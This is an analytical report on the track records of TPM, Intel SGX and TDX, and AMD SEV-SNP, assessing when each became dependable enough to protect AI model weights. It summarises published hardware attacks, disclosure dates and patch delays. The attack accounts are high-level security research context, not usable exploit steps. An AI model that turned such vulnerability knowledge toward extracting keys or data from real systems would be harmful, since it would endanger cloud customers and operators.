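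*AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that PCs with the Winbond chips need new hardware and those with AMD's probably need new firmware. None of the companies involved has committed to fixing the underlying flaws, and Winbond has known about its flaw since January 2025. Microsoft raised the minimum length it recommends for a Windows Hello PIN to six digits.

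### In use, but dependable against whom?

By late 2026, Windows Hello was the main way of logging in on more than a billion Windows 11 devices, and the TPM protects its PINs. The chip itself came into default use in July 2016, and disk encryption followed in October 2024. Attestation is still not used by default. Companies can have their laptops report measurements to a server and use the results to decide which machines to trust, but an ordinary buyer has to set this up. Of the three, attestation is the least encouraging for AI weight security, because a company that rents a server depends on it before sending its key.

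The hardware is also still changing. Microsoft worked with chip makers to build its security processor, Pluton, into their CPUs, but in July 2026 it announced in its documentation that it was phasing out Pluton's TPM function on AMD and Qualcomm chips. In August, the Trusted Computing Group published guidance on which TPMs count as ready for quantum-resistant cryptography, according to Help Net Security's *New TCG guidance gives buyers a way to test PQC-ready TPM claims* (2026).

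The TPM is more dependable against some attackers than others. Someone who steals a disk but not the computer can't use the sealed key. Allowing two years of use after Windows Vista, the TPM became dependable against this kind of theft in 2009. For PCs with Infineon's faulty library, the date may be as late as 2019, two years after the repairs.

For owners who install updates, 2020 is a reasonable date for when the TPM became dependable against malicious software that controls the operating system. In 2018, researchers reported a design flaw in TPM 2.0 that let attackers forge register values, and different hardware needed separate firmware updates to fix it. Fixes for later flaws of this kind have generally been available by the time the flaws became public. For example, fixes for two serious flaws in AMD's TPM code had been out since May 2026, according to TechSpot's *AMD's TPM implementation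 includes two high-severity flaws* (2026).

Microsoft says that BitLocker addresses data theft from lost or stolen computers, and it recommends a PIN against thieves willing to open the case and solder. An attack that breaks PINs of the usual length on many PCs has gone unrepaired since November 2026. Even a thief without tools might get in through Windows. *New Windows 11 lock screen zero-day unlocks BitLocker-protected PCs* (Ferreira, 2026) described a way past the lock screen that took a few keystrokes. The fault is in Windows, but the TPM had already released the disk key. Therefore, 24 years after the first PC with the chip, the TPM does not count as dependable against computer theft, the threat Microsoft markets it for.

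A state with physical access faces even fewer obstacles, since $200 of equipment has been enough to extract all the secrets from a firmware TPM. Discrete chips are harder to break into, but people have done it. In 2010, the security researcher Christopher Tarnovsky reported extracting secrets from an Infineon TPM after six months of work. The same year, a CIA team told an internal conference that it had extracted secrets from TPMs by measuring their power use. The public learned of the CIA's work in 2015 from documents Edward Snowden had leaked.

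## The gap between shipping and withstanding attack in Intel SGX

Intel took two years to turn SGX from a published design into a product, which is quick for security hardware, but making it hard to break took far longer. Researchers defeated its main guarantee three years after the first processors went on sale and published at least five more breaks over the next five years. SGX is a closer precedent than the TPM for protecting AI weights because it runs the customer's own program, which a company serving a model from a rented machine would need.

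### How an enclave works

A programmer using SGX puts the part of an application that handles secrets into an enclave and runs the rest as ordinary, untrusted software. In Costan and Devadas's example, a service processes confidential medical images. The code that decrypts and analyses the images belongs in the enclave, while the code that receives the uploads can stay outside because it only handles encrypted files.

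The processor sets aside a region of memory for enclaves. To create an enclave, the operating system asks the processor to copy the program into this region in four-kilobyte pages, and the processor records which enclave owns each page. The operating system can see everything it loads, so a new enclave contains no secrets yet.

The processor hashes the pages as they go in. Once the operating system declares the enclave complete, the processor fixes the hash as the enclave's measurement and stops accepting new pages by this route.

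From then on, the processor blocks all other software, including the operating system and the hypervisor, from reading or changing the enclave's pages. Programs outside can enter the enclave only through special instructions. When the operating system interrupts an enclave, the processor saves the contents of its registers inside the enclave, then fills the registers with dummy values. It also encrypts whatever the enclave writes to the memory chips. But the operating system still decides when the enclave runs and where its pages go. This let SGX work with existing operating systems, but it also made many of the attacks on SGX possible.

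For attestation, the enclave gets a report from the processor that contains the enclave's measurement and its developer's identity. It passes the report to the quoting enclave, a small program that Intel wrote and signed, which signs the contents with the machine's attestation key. In the original scheme, the customer sent the result to an Intel service that checked the signature. If the signature is valid and the measurement is the one the customer expected, the customer sends the secrets over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

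The attestation key comes from Intel's servers when the machine first sets up SGX. The processor stores it encrypted with a sealing key that only the quoting enclave on that processor can obtain. Other enclaves get their own sealing keys for saving data to disk. All of these keys depend on secrets that Intel builds into the chip.

SGX's attestation is much easier to use than the TPM's because a customer needs to recognise only the measurement of one enclave, rather than the measurements of everything that loaded when the computer started.

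### Onto PCs and off again

Intel's engineers described SGX in 2013, and the company introduced it in 2015 with its Skylake processors. It took two years to get from Intel's proposal to the first chips, or 15 years counting from XOM, the academic design from 2000.

Costan and Devadas studied SGX's design soon after its release and concluded that a security-conscious developer could not in good conscience rely on it for remote computation. They were also troubled that Intel had to approve every enclave a computer's owner wanted to run. Intel's patents linked this approval to a licensing scheme, which would have given the company power over any industry that came to depend on enclaves.

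PowerDVD, the only program licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on a PC, was one of the few consumer products to use SGX. It kept the discs' decryption keys in an enclave, out of reach of the PC's owner. But SGX only benefits a PC if developers write enclaves for their programs, and most never did. Intel began dropping SGX from its consumer processors in 2021, before it had come into default use.

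SGX survived on servers. Microsoft's Azure cloud made SGX machines generally available in 2020, five years after the first chips, and Genkin and Garman, in *SGX.Fail*, described the technology as "moving from clients to servers". Intel still maintains it. Intel's *2025.1 IPU* (2025), an advisory from February 2025, announced new microcode for a flaw that could stop SGX from working. (Microcode is the processor's built-in, updatable control code.)

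### Six breaks in five years

Before 2018, attacks on enclaves relied on bugs in a particular enclave's software or on side channels, according to *Risk Analysis of Intel’s SGX and Other TEEs* (2023). Intel had excluded both from its threat model. Later attacks exploited the processor itself, and most took advantage of the way processors run instructions ahead of time.

To save time, a modern processor predicts what a program will do next and starts on it early. If the prediction was wrong, or if the program wasn't allowed to read data it used, the processor discards the results. The discarded work still leaves traces in the cache, and an attacker can sometimes recover the data from them.

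Foreshadow, published on August 14, 2018, used such traces to read an enclave's entire memory. The attack worked even if the victim's program had no flaws and wasn't running. Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018), in *Foreshadow*, extracted the attestation key from Intel's quoting enclave and then convinced a remote party that code they controlled outside SGX was running in a genuine enclave. Intel's *Q3 2018 Speculative Execution Side Channel Update* (2018) lists the sixth, seventh and eighth generations of Core processors as affected, along with two families of Xeon server chips. Intel had learned of the flaw on January 3 and released corrected microcode before publication. It later revoked the stolen keys.

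Foreshadow is the safer choice for the first break because nothing in the enclave's own code could have prevented it. *SgxPectre Attacks* (2018), first posted that February, arguably puts the first break six months earlier. It describes the theft of attestation keys through a related flaw called Spectre, but the attack works only if the enclave contains certain patterns of code, which a developer can remove.

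Unlike Foreshadow, which let attackers read an enclave, Plundervolt let them corrupt its calculations. Intel's processors allow privileged software to adjust their supply voltage. In *Plundervolt*, Murdock, Oswald and colleagues used this control to cause errors inside the processor and recovered complete cryptographic keys from the faulty results. SGX's memory checks did not catch them because the errors happened before the results reached memory. The attack affected the sixth to tenth generations of Core processors. The researchers told Intel on June 7, 2019, and Intel disclosed the flaw on December 10 with a firmware update that locked the voltage at its default.

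Load Value Injection (LVI) became public three months later, on March 10, 2020, according to AnandTech's *Load Value Injection*. An attacker could inject false data into an enclave's speculative execution and make it leak secrets. Van Bulck, Moghimi and colleagues had reported the flaw 11 months earlier (*LVI*, 2020), but no microcode update could fix it. Developers had to rebuild their enclaves with instructions that stop the processor from working ahead, and in prototypes the full fix made programs 2 to 19 times slower. Intel's newest processors at the time, the Ice Lake family, appeared to be unaffected.

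Intel replied that LVI was not a practical attack where the operating system and hypervisor are trusted. That may be true, but people buy SGX because they do not trust that software. Intel accepts in its guidance that a malicious operating system makes the attack easier.

SGAxe, an attack published in June 2020, showed that SGX was still vulnerable after the earlier repairs. In *CacheOut*, Van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues (2020) extracted attestation keys from a fully updated machine that Intel rated as trusted. The attack mostly affected processors released before the end of 2018. Intel had to distribute new microcode and invalidate all previous attestation keys. The underlying flaw also exposed data outside enclaves, and the researchers extracted data from other programs and virtual machines, including the weights of a neural network.

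ÆPIC Leak, published on August 9, 2022, exploited a simpler mistake, in which the processor returned leftover data when software read certain addresses it was never supposed to read. The attack needed no side channel, and *ÆPIC Leak* (Borrello, Kogler and colleagues, 2022) reports extracting attestation keys within seconds. The flaw affected Ice Lake, which LVI had not affected, and some later processors. Borrello, Kogler and colleagues told owners who did not rely on SGX that they had nothing to worry about.

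In August 2023, Daniel Moghimi, who had worked on TPM-FAIL, published Downfall, an attack that exposed data in vector registers. Processors use these registers for encryption and for copying memory. Help Net Security's *Downfall attacks can gather passwords, encryption keys from Intel processors* lists the Skylake, Tiger Lake and Ice Lake families as affected and says newer designs block the attack. Intel had known about it for almost a year and had a microcode fix ready on the day of publication. Intel no longer supported Skylake desktop processors, so it did not fix them. The first generation of chips with SGX therefore remains vulnerable, and its owners can fix this only by buying new hardware.

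| Break | Published | Months since previous break | What SGX lost | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | August 2018 | About 36 since first processors | Secrecy of enclave memory; attestation | Microcode, before publication |
| Plundervolt | December 2019 | 16 | Correctness of calculations; secrecy of keys | Firmware, sent to PC makers by publication |
| LVI | March 2020 | 3 | Secrecy of enclave data | Rebuilt enclaves, at a cost in speed |
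| SGAxe | June 2020 | 3 | Secrecy of enclave memory; attestation | Microcode and new keys |
| ÆPIC Leak | August 2022 | 26 | Secrecy of enclave memory; attestation | November 2022 to January 2023 |
| Downfall | August 2023 | 12 | Secrecy of data in vector registers | Microcode at publication; none for Skylake desktops |

The average interval is 12 months, although three of the six breaks came within six months. The table leaves out several attacks. A group of related flaws in May 2019 exposed data as it moved through the processor, and in November 2020 PLATYPUS recovered keys by reading the processor's built-in power meter.

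### What one leaked key can do

A stolen attestation key lets an attacker pass off any program as a genuine enclave, and SGX's original attestation scheme made such keys hard to trace. To protect owners' privacy, Intel used group signatures, which show that some processor in a large group signed a report without revealing which one. A customer who hears that somebody has extracted a key from one machine may therefore be unable to identify that machine's reports. Van Bulck and colleagues concluded that one compromised machine is enough to erode trust in all the others. *CacheOut* demonstrated this with a Twitter bot that signed reports for anyone who asked, including people without an SGX machine.

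Secret Network is a blockchain that uses SGX to keep transactions private. By October 2022 its market value was about $150 million. Each computer on the network runs an enclave, and all the enclaves hold the same master secret, called the consensus seed. When a new computer joins and passes attestation, an existing one sends it the seed.

*SoK*, by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, describes how the researchers bought a server with a processor vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak and registered it as a node on a blockchain network. Nodes that proposed new blocks had to put up a deposit of about $35,000, but an ordinary node only had to pass attestation, and Genkin and Garman put the cost of joining at less than a dollar. Two months after ÆPIC Leak became public, Intel's attestation service still rated such machines as fully trusted. The researchers extracted a seed that could decrypt every private transaction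 since the network's launch in 2020, though they decrypted only their own. They also extracted the server's attestation key, which they expected would let an attacker run a fake node without SGX.

The network's users did not lose money, because its designers had relied on SGX to keep transactions private but not to prevent theft. Secret Network stopped new registrations, blocked the vulnerable processor types and switched to a new seed, but anyone who had copied the old seed could still read the older transactions. An AI company would face the same problem after a leak, since a new key does not protect weights that somebody has already copied.

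Researchers later attacked Secret Network's test version through Intel's third-generation Xeon Scalable server processors, using a method that Intel considers out of scope. Secret Network changed the seed again, suspended new registrations and restricted the network to a list of known computers. The restriction gave up much of the benefit of using SGX, because attestation was supposed to let strangers' machines join safely.

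### Why the breaks kept coming

An enclave has private memory, but it runs on the same circuits as the software it is meant to be protected from. It shares caches and the hardware that predicts a program's next step. Until Plundervolt, it also shared a voltage setting that the operating system could change. In *How Trusted Execution Environments Fuel Research on Microarchitectural Attacks*, Schwarz and Gruss explain that a shared component leaks when its state depends on the data passing through it and an attacker can infer that state. Much of what makes a processor fast meets both conditions. A cache, for example, is useful because it stores what a program used recently.

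Separating the components would slow processors down. Hyperthreading, which lets many Intel processors run two programs at once on one core, causes many of the leaks. Schwarz and Gruss cite measurements by Red Hat, a software company, in which turning it off reduced performance by up to 30% on average, depending on the work. Cloud providers depend on the capacity that hyperthreading adds.

SGX's attackers are also unusually powerful because they control the operating system. They can pause an enclave after every instruction, repeat a step as often as they like and keep other programs from disturbing their measurements. Researchers built and shared software tools for this, which made each new attack easier to develop.

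Intel mostly repaired one leak at a time. After flaws were disclosed in May 2019, it recommended overwriting certain internal buffers. *CacheOut* then showed how to move data into those buffers after the overwriting, through an undocumented path that the researchers understood only after discussions with Intel. Sanctum, an academic design, instead clears or divides the shared components in advance. Van Schaik and colleagues criticise Intel for not doing this and note that processors that escape one attack usually need similar repairs after a later one.

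SGX's bad record is partly due to how much attention it received. It was in most new PCs, its threat model was ambitious, and breaking it made for a good paper. A rival with fewer published breaks may have had fewer people trying to break it. But the flaws were real, and the one Foreshadow exploited had been present since the first SGX processors in 2015, including the three years in which SGX had a clean record.

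### Repairs that travel by firmware

Even when Intel has a repair ready, its customers may wait months for it. SGX does not trust the operating system, so an ordinary system update cannot restore a machine's trusted status under the original attestation scheme. The new microcode has to load before the processor derives its keys, so it arrives in an update to the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer. Each manufacturer has to test that update on each of its products, and Intel tells customers that it cannot control when its partners release the updates.

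Van Schaik and colleagues measured how long repairs took to reach products by downloading every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers. They found about 5,300 cases in which an update repaired one of six known SGX flaws on a product for the first time. For the typical manufacturer, half of the products had the repair 52 days after the flaw became public. HP took 25 days and Lenovo 125. These figures understate the delay because they leave out products that never got a repair and owners who never installed one. For comparison, an earlier study of software found that about 79% of flaws had a fix by the day of disclosure.

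Because of the delay, anyone who runs a service with SGX must decide whether to accept machines that lack the latest fix. Rejecting them means losing customers who have done nothing wrong, while accepting them lets an attacker use an old flaw. PowerDVD accepted them, presumably because most people who want to watch a film will not update their BIOS first, and van Schaik and colleagues extracted the disc keys.

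Intel faced a similar choice after ÆPIC Leak, because its attestation service treated all customers alike. Some customers wanted vulnerable machines rejected immediately, while others needed time to update. Intel first planned to stop trusting unpatched machines by March 7, 2023, seven months after the flaw became public. After van Schaik and colleagues reported the attack on Secret Network, Intel moved the deadline up to November 29, 2022 for some machines and to January 2023 for popular servers and desktops.

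Intel has since enabled operating systems to install microcode and restore trusted status on machines that use a newer form of attestation. An AI company with its own data centre could also update faster than the owner of a home PC. But the company would still depend on Intel to write the fix, and Intel knew about Foreshadow for seven months before publication and about Downfall for nearly a year.

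### Whose job is it to stop side channels?

Intel said from the start that SGX does not protect against side channels and that developers must write enclaves that do not leak. That is a reasonable demand for some leaks, because cryptographers have for years written software that takes the same time and accesses the same memory whatever its secret is. Such software reveals very little to an observer. Writing it is much harder outside cryptography, and van Schaik and colleagues still consider general protection of memory access patterns an open research problem.

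Schwarz and Gruss object that the attacker has the full powers of the operating system, while the enclave has only those of an ordinary program. Code that was safe on a normal computer can therefore leak data inside SGX, and a developer would have to be an expert on processor design to prevent it. Even an expert could not have prevented Foreshadow or ÆPIC Leak by writing better code. Van Schaik and colleagues sort the known attacks by who has to fix them, and they list these two, along with Plundervolt and Downfall, as Intel's to fix.

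They assign responsibility for LVI to the developer, because on existing chips only a change to the enclave's software can mitigate it. But the flaw was in the processor, and later chips fixed it in hardware.

Schwarz and Gruss, who helped discover several of these attacks, also answer the complaint that such research concerns only a niche product under artificial conditions. By studying how enclaves leak through branch predictors, researchers learned how those predictors behave, which contributed to the discovery of Spectre, an attack that affects ordinary programs on most modern processors. While investigating Foreshadow, Intel itself found that a related attack let one cloud customer's virtual machine read another's data. Cloud providers had to turn off hyperthreading or stop letting different customers share a core, which roughly halved the number of their smallest virtual machines.

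### When SGX became dependable

SGX went almost three years without a break after its launch, but few customers relied on it in routine production then. The 26 months between SGAxe and ÆPIC Leak do not pass the two-year test, because PLATYPUS falls inside that period. Intel did not repair two of the affected processor families until early 2021, which leaves less than 20 months before ÆPIC Leak.

The next two-year count starts in January 2023, when Intel finished dealing with ÆPIC Leak on popular machines. It ends in January 2025 if Downfall did not interrupt it, or in late 2025 if customers needed some months to tell repaired machines from unrepaired ones. SGX could therefore be considered dependable against an attacker who uses only software in 2025 at the earliest, 10 years after the first SGX processors and 12 years after Intel proposed the technology. This applies only to processors that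 Intel still supports and to enclaves whose developers have dealt with side channels.

*Risk Analysis of Intel's SGX and Other TEEs* recommends a stricter standard: waiting to rely on a TEE until researchers find only about one attestation-breaking flaw every three years, and even then using it only for less critical purposes. Foreshadow, SGAxe and ÆPIC Leak, three such flaws in SGX, came about two years apart, too often to meet that standard.

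Attacks that require physical access should be counted separately. In August 2024, a researcher said he had extracted the root keys from an SGX processor. Intel (2024) replied that the researchers had physical access to machines that lacked current updates and were not properly configured.

### Starting again with TDX

Intel's newer TEE, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), went on sale in 2023. It protects a whole virtual machine, so a customer can move existing software into it without splitting the program in two. However, *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* (Kisand and Randmets, 2025) explains that a protected virtual machine usually contains a full Linux system and many other programs, and that a flaw in any of them may expose the secrets. An SGX enclave, by contrast, can be small enough to audit, and its developer has to list every way in and out.

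TDX benefits from the repairs Intel made for SGX, and the first servers to offer it already blocked Downfall. But it also shares circuits with untrusted software, and Kisand and Randmets judge that most of the ways to attack SGX remain relevant. By February 2025, about two years after TDX went on sale, their catalogue included two newer attacks, Heckler and TDXdown. In Heckler, a malicious hypervisor sends false interrupts to the protected machine. TDXdown gets around a defence Intel had built to stop attackers from stepping through a program one instruction at a time. TEE.fail followed in October 2025 and TDXRay in 2026. Of these last two, only TEE.fail needs physical access.

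## Completing a promise over several versions in AMD SEV

AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) was designed from the beginning to protect whole virtual machines, and it went on sale in 2017, six years before Intel's TDX. But the first version lacked two protections that a customer needs against a dishonest operator. AMD sold the first processors with both in 2021, and since 2023 researchers have repeatedly broken SEV on those processors and their successors.

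### A key for each virtual machine

A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and one server can run many of them under a hypervisor. SEV gives each VM its own encryption key. A small security processor on the chip, which also runs AMD's firmware TPM, manages the key and loads it into the memory controller. The controller uses the key to encrypt the VM's memory. Data is unencrypted inside the processor, so the hardware labels it with the VM's number to prevent other software from using it. A hypervisor that reads the VM's memory gets only ciphertext, the encrypted form of the data.

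The VM's operating system decides which pages of memory to keep private and which to share with the hypervisor, for example to send data over a network. Applications run unchanged, unlike with SGX. When the VM starts, the security processor measures its initial software, and the customer checks the measurement before sending the key that decrypts the VM's disk.

AMD's early descriptions of SEV were ambitious but inconsistent. In *AMD x86 Memory Encryption Technologies*, a talk to Linux developers, AMD's security architect promised protection from "administrator tampering, and untrusted Hypervisor" (Kaplan, 2016). But a table later in the slides mentions only a "vulnerable" hypervisor, meaning one with bugs that an outsider might exploit. A company that distrusts the owner of a rented server needs protection from an untrusted hypervisor, because the owner can install a hostile one.

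### What the first version left open

A processor keeps the values it is working on in registers. Whenever a VM stopped running, the first version of SEV saved the VM's registers in memory that the hypervisor could read, and the saved values might include an encryption key. *Protecting VM Register State with SEV-ES* (Kaplan, 2017) pointed out that a hypervisor could also change the saved values, for example to make the VM skip a security check.

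SEV-ES (Encrypted State) closed this gap. The processor encrypts the registers with the VM's key before it passes control to the hypervisor, and it stores a check value where no software on the CPU can reach it. If the saved registers have changed, the processor does not resume the VM. The hypervisor still needs some register values because it emulates disks and other devices for the VM. SEV-ES therefore added a signal called the #VC exception, which lets the VM's operating system control which values it shares.

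AMD published this design in February 2017, four months before it launched the first processors with SEV, so it knew about the gap when it began selling them.

The other gap was in memory integrity, because SEV did not check that a page still held what the VM had written there. The hypervisor decides where each of the VM's pages sits in the server's memory, so it could restore an old copy of a page or swap one page for another without the key. In 2018, an attack called SEVered exploited this to make a web server inside an encrypted VM send out the VM's memory in readable form. According to *Lost in the Pages* (2025), attackers could still remap a VM's memory under SEV-ES to make it expose confidential data or run unwanted code.

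Processor designers already knew how to close this gap. The academic design AEGIS had closed it in 2003, and Intel's SGX design in 2013.

### How SNP tracks every page

SEV-SNP (Secure Nested Paging) enforces AMD's (2020) rule that if a VM can read a private page, it must read the value it last wrote there. To do this, the processor keeps a reverse map table (RMP) with one entry for every four-kilobyte page of memory that VMs may use. Each entry records, among other things, which VM owns the page, the address at which the page should appear to that VM, and whether the VM has accepted it (Kalra and Roth, 2022).

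The processor checks the table whenever software writes to memory or a VM reads one of its private pages. Only a page's owner may write to it, so the hypervisor can't overwrite a VM's page with junk or an old copy. Each entry holds only one VM address, so the hypervisor can't map the same page to two addresses either.

The hypervisor still has to assign memory pages, which it does through a special instruction. But a newly assigned page starts out as not accepted, and only the VM can accept it. Suppose a VM has accepted page X at address A, and the hypervisor then tries to substitute page Y. The VM has never accepted Y, so its next access to A causes an exception. Because the VM has already accepted a page at A, it can identify the exception as an attack by the hypervisor and shut down. This defence requires the VM's operating system never to accept two pages for the same address.

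SNP also widened the threat model to treat the hypervisor, the BIOS, other VMs and plug-in devices as malicious and possibly working together. But the table controls only what software and devices do through the processor, and AMD excluded attacks on the memory wiring of a running machine. Because of that exclusion, AMD planned no fix for Battering RAM, a 2025 attack that requires access to the motherboard, as its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* explains.

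### Fourteen months to a chip, eight years to Linux

AMD took 14 months to go from white paper to chip for both SEV and SNP. WikiChip dates the first SEV paper to April 2016, and SemiAccurate's *AMD's Epyc is a major advance in security* (2017) described the feature in June 2017 as part of AMD's new EPYC server processors. The SNP paper came out in January 2020, and the third generation of EPYC, the first to support SNP, followed in March 2021.

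Software support took longer. A server that runs protected VMs needs a hypervisor that supports the feature, and many servers use KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux.

| Version | What it added | White paper | First chips | KVM support in standard Linux | Years from paper to KVM support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEV | Encrypted memory | April 2016 | June 2017 | April 2018 | 2 |
| SEV-ES | Encrypted registers | February 2017 | 2017 at the earliest | Early 2021 | 4 |
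| SEV-SNP | Memory integrity | January 2020 | March 2021 | September 2024 | 4.7 |

AMD's documents differ on which chips first had SEV-ES. *SEV-SNP Overview*, a set of AMD slides by Singh, lists the feature for the first two generations of EPYC, while a later AMD list assigns it to the second generation.

From July 2022, Linux could run inside a VM protected by SNP, but it could not host one. AMD's engineers kept the hosting code outside the standard version of Linux while they revised it through at least ten rounds of review. In *The rest of the 6.11 merge window*, Corbet (2024) reported that initial hosting support had gone into Linux 6.11 and expected that version to be released on September 15, 2024. Phoronix's *Initial AMD SEV-SNP KVM Guest VM Support Merged Into Linux 6.11* noted that the host could not yet supply the certificates that a customer uses to check an attestation.

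The big cloud companies adopted SNP without waiting for standard Linux to support it. *WeSee* (2024) reports that SNP was in production on Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon's AWS by April 2024, so it reached the cloud at most three years after the first chips. These companies have engineers who can maintain their own hypervisors. An AI company that wanted to run SNP in its own data centre with standard software would have had to wait until late 2024.

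The 14 months from paper to chip probably reflect when AMD chose to publish, since engineers must finish a design before a factory can make it. AMD described protection from an untrusted hypervisor in 2016, but customers waited almost five years for a chip designed to provide it and more than eight years for support in standard Linux. Counted from XOM in 2000, the chip took 21 years and the Linux support took 24.

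### Attacks on the keys and the encryption

Attestation in the early versions of SEV had a weakness that a firmware update could not fix. In 2019, researchers exploited flaws in the security processor's firmware to extract the key used to authenticate a first-generation chip. Correcting the firmware did not change the key, so anyone who had stolen it could keep forging attestations. Customers also could not independently verify which firmware a chip was running, because the security processor reported its own firmware version.

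In SNP, the chip computes the signing key from a secret in its fuses and the version numbers of all the trusted firmware. Old firmware can't compute the key for a newer version, so a customer who receives a correctly signed attestation can tell whether the operator has installed a fix.

This works only while the secret stays in the chip. In 2021, researchers with physical access extracted the necessary secrets from all three generations of EPYC by disturbing the security processor's power supply. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract the seed of the signing key from a third-generation chip using only software. An attacker with the seed could sign as any firmware version, so a customer could no longer tell a repaired chip from an unrepaired one. The researchers reported their two attacks to AMD in January and April 2026 and discussed possible mitigations with the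 company.

The encryption also leaks information, because the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. AMD let the hypervisor read a VM's ciphertext because it considered the encryption sufficient to keep the data secret, so a hypervisor can see when a value changes and when it changes back. CipherLeaks, a 2021 attack, used these patterns to recover keys from cryptographic software written to reveal nothing through its timing. AMD had told developers to write software this way as a defence against side channels.

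AMD responded with advice on writing software that limits this leak. Later processors also have an optional feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory. In the meantime, *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) found that SNP's functions for moving a VM's pages gave a hypervisor another way to exploit the predictable encryption and learn the VM's data.

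### Attacks on the new protections

Each protection that AMD added brought new parts that could fail. Two attacks published in 2024, *Heckler* and *WeSee*, abused the interrupts and exceptions that a hypervisor can send to a VM. *Heckler* also worked against Intel's TDX. *WeSee* sent fake #VC exceptions, a type that AMD had introduced with SEV-ES, to steal encryption keys from a web server, change a VM's firewall rules and gain full control of its operating system.

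AMD had anticipated this danger. Its 2020 white paper described an optional mode in which the hypervisor can send a VM only one kind of exception, which should have ruled out false #VC exceptions. But in 2022, Kalra and Roth still listed Linux support for this mode as future work, so customers using standard software could not switch it on.

The reverse map table has been a more serious problem. It protects itself as well as the VMs, but only after the security processor has set it up. *RMPocalypse* (2025) showed that a single write to the table during setup could defeat all of SNP's guarantees on every processor generation that supported it.

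The setup also depends on the BIOS, which configures the connections between the parts of the chip. AMD's threat model treats the BIOS as malicious, because the cloud provider controls it. *Fabricked* (2026) exploited this contradiction to corrupt the table, and AMD issued a fix. Months later, *Mior* (2026) corrupted it again through a separate flaw.

The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that researchers at ETH Zurich used the Mior attack to read and change a protected VM's memory in all 1,000 attempts. They could also make a malicious VM's attestation describe a harmless one. The attack needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus a device such as a graphics card. It worked on a fifth-generation EPYC processor with ciphertext hiding turned on, and the researchers think the third and fourth generations may also be vulnerable.

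In 2026, ETH Zurich researchers found two more attacks, both through the security processor's links to the rest of the chip. *BreakFAST* (2026) reports faking attestations and turning on debugging in production VMs. *STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) reports gaining read and write access to memory inside a VM that had passed attestation.

### Attacks through shared circuits

SEV shares SGX's basic problem, which is that the protected software and its attacker run on the same processor. CacheWarp, published in November 2023, let a hypervisor undo some of a VM's recent memory writes, which broke SNP's central guarantee of integrity. AMD released new microcode for third-generation chips. In 2026, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues showed another way to defeat SNP's integrity in *StackWarp*. They used a part of the processor that earlier attacks had largely ignored to manipulate the register that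 holds the location of a program's temporary data.

Skyfall, which became public in the same week as Mior, again exposed the registers that SEV-ES was meant to protect. SEV-ES encrypts a VM's registers when the processor saves them, but a readable copy can remain in the cache. The Skyfall team, from ETH Zurich and Google, recovered register values and a disk encryption key from a test VM, although they had modified the VM so that it paused at the right moment. They say a real attacker could instead use a known technique for stepping through a VM. AMD had addressed a related group of flaws in July 2025, and *SKYFALL* attributes the new attack partly to gaps in those fixes.

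AMD also excludes some leaks from its threat model. A hypervisor may work out which program a VM is running by watching its memory accesses and the processor's performance counters. AMD excluded this leak because it considered a customer's data more sensitive than the customer's code. *Lost in the Pages* used such patterns to recover the code. An AI company might object, since someone who steals a model's weights also needs to know its architecture.

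### Did shipping early help?

The case for AMD's approach is that a partial product gave researchers something to attack, and AMD used what they found. AMD added memory integrity three years after SEVered, and verifiable firmware versions after the key theft of 2019. Ciphertext hiding responds fairly directly to CipherLeaks. SEV was also useful before it was complete, because an intruder who could read a server's memory but not control its hypervisor would get only ciphertext. If AMD had waited for a finished design, its customers would have had no such protection from AMD until 2021.

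But attacks didn't prompt SEV-ES, which AMD announced before SEV was on sale. They were probably only part of the reason for SNP, because AEGIS had dealt with memory integrity 14 years before AMD's first SEV chip. AMD may have left memory integrity out to save time or money. If so, customers were using an unfinished product while AMD completed a design it already knew it needed.

Customers had reason to believe that the protection was finished. Kaplan wrote in 2017 that SEV-ES would protect registers from "a malicious hypervisor". In 2020, AMD wrote that both SEV and SEV-ES had assumed a hypervisor that was "benign but vulnerable". Yet *AMD Memory Encryption* (Kaplan, Powell and Woller, October 2021), a revision of the first white paper, still told cloud customers that even a malicious administrator could not access the data in a VM protected by SEV. AMD's 2020 paper carries a disclaimer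 that its descriptions are goals and not guarantees, but a customer who relied on the main text would have been misled.

SEVered counts as a break because AMD excluded hostile hypervisors from SEV's threat model only afterwards. The first break therefore came in 2018, about a year after the first chips. SNP needs new circuits and processor instructions, so no update could add it to those chips. Their owners had to buy third-generation processors to get memory integrity.

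For model weights, the case against shipping early is stronger than the case for it, because a later version can't help a company whose weights were stolen through a gap in an earlier one. Shipping early makes sense if customers treat the first versions as experiments and keep valuable data off them, which is hard to do when the vendor describes those versions as protection from the operator.

The attacks have not become rare or mild with time either. Researchers disclosed at least seven attacks on SNP in 2026, and several gave the host full access to a VM's memory. Part of the reason is that researchers are paying attention to SNP. ETH Zurich researchers contributed to most of the seven, so the count might have been much lower if one laboratory had chosen a different subject. A state could assign far more people to the same work. Some of the newer attacks do require more of the attacker.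 Mior, for example, requires control of the BIOS as well as the hypervisor. That helps against an intruder who has broken into only the hypervisor, but the operator of a rented server controls both.

SNP is not yet dependable even against the attacker AMD designed it for. The 32 months between the first chips and CacheWarp don't count as two years of routine use, because standard Linux could not run inside a protected VM for the first 16 of them. Later breaks have come too close together to leave a two-year gap. AMD dated its firmware fix for Mior August 12, 2026, three months before the attack became public, but planned to send the platform update to server makers only in December. Customers have to get the update from those makers, so SNP can't pass the two-year test before December 2028, more than 12 years after AMD first described SEV. Third-generation chips may never pass it unless AMD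 can stop the theft of their signing seed in a way customers can verify.

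## Attackers with physical access to the machine

The earliest dates for calling SGX and SEV-SNP dependable apply only to software attacks. An attacker who can open the server has cheaper methods, most of which Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models. RAND intends SL5 to stop states, which can bribe a technician, break into a building or tamper with a server on its way to the customer.

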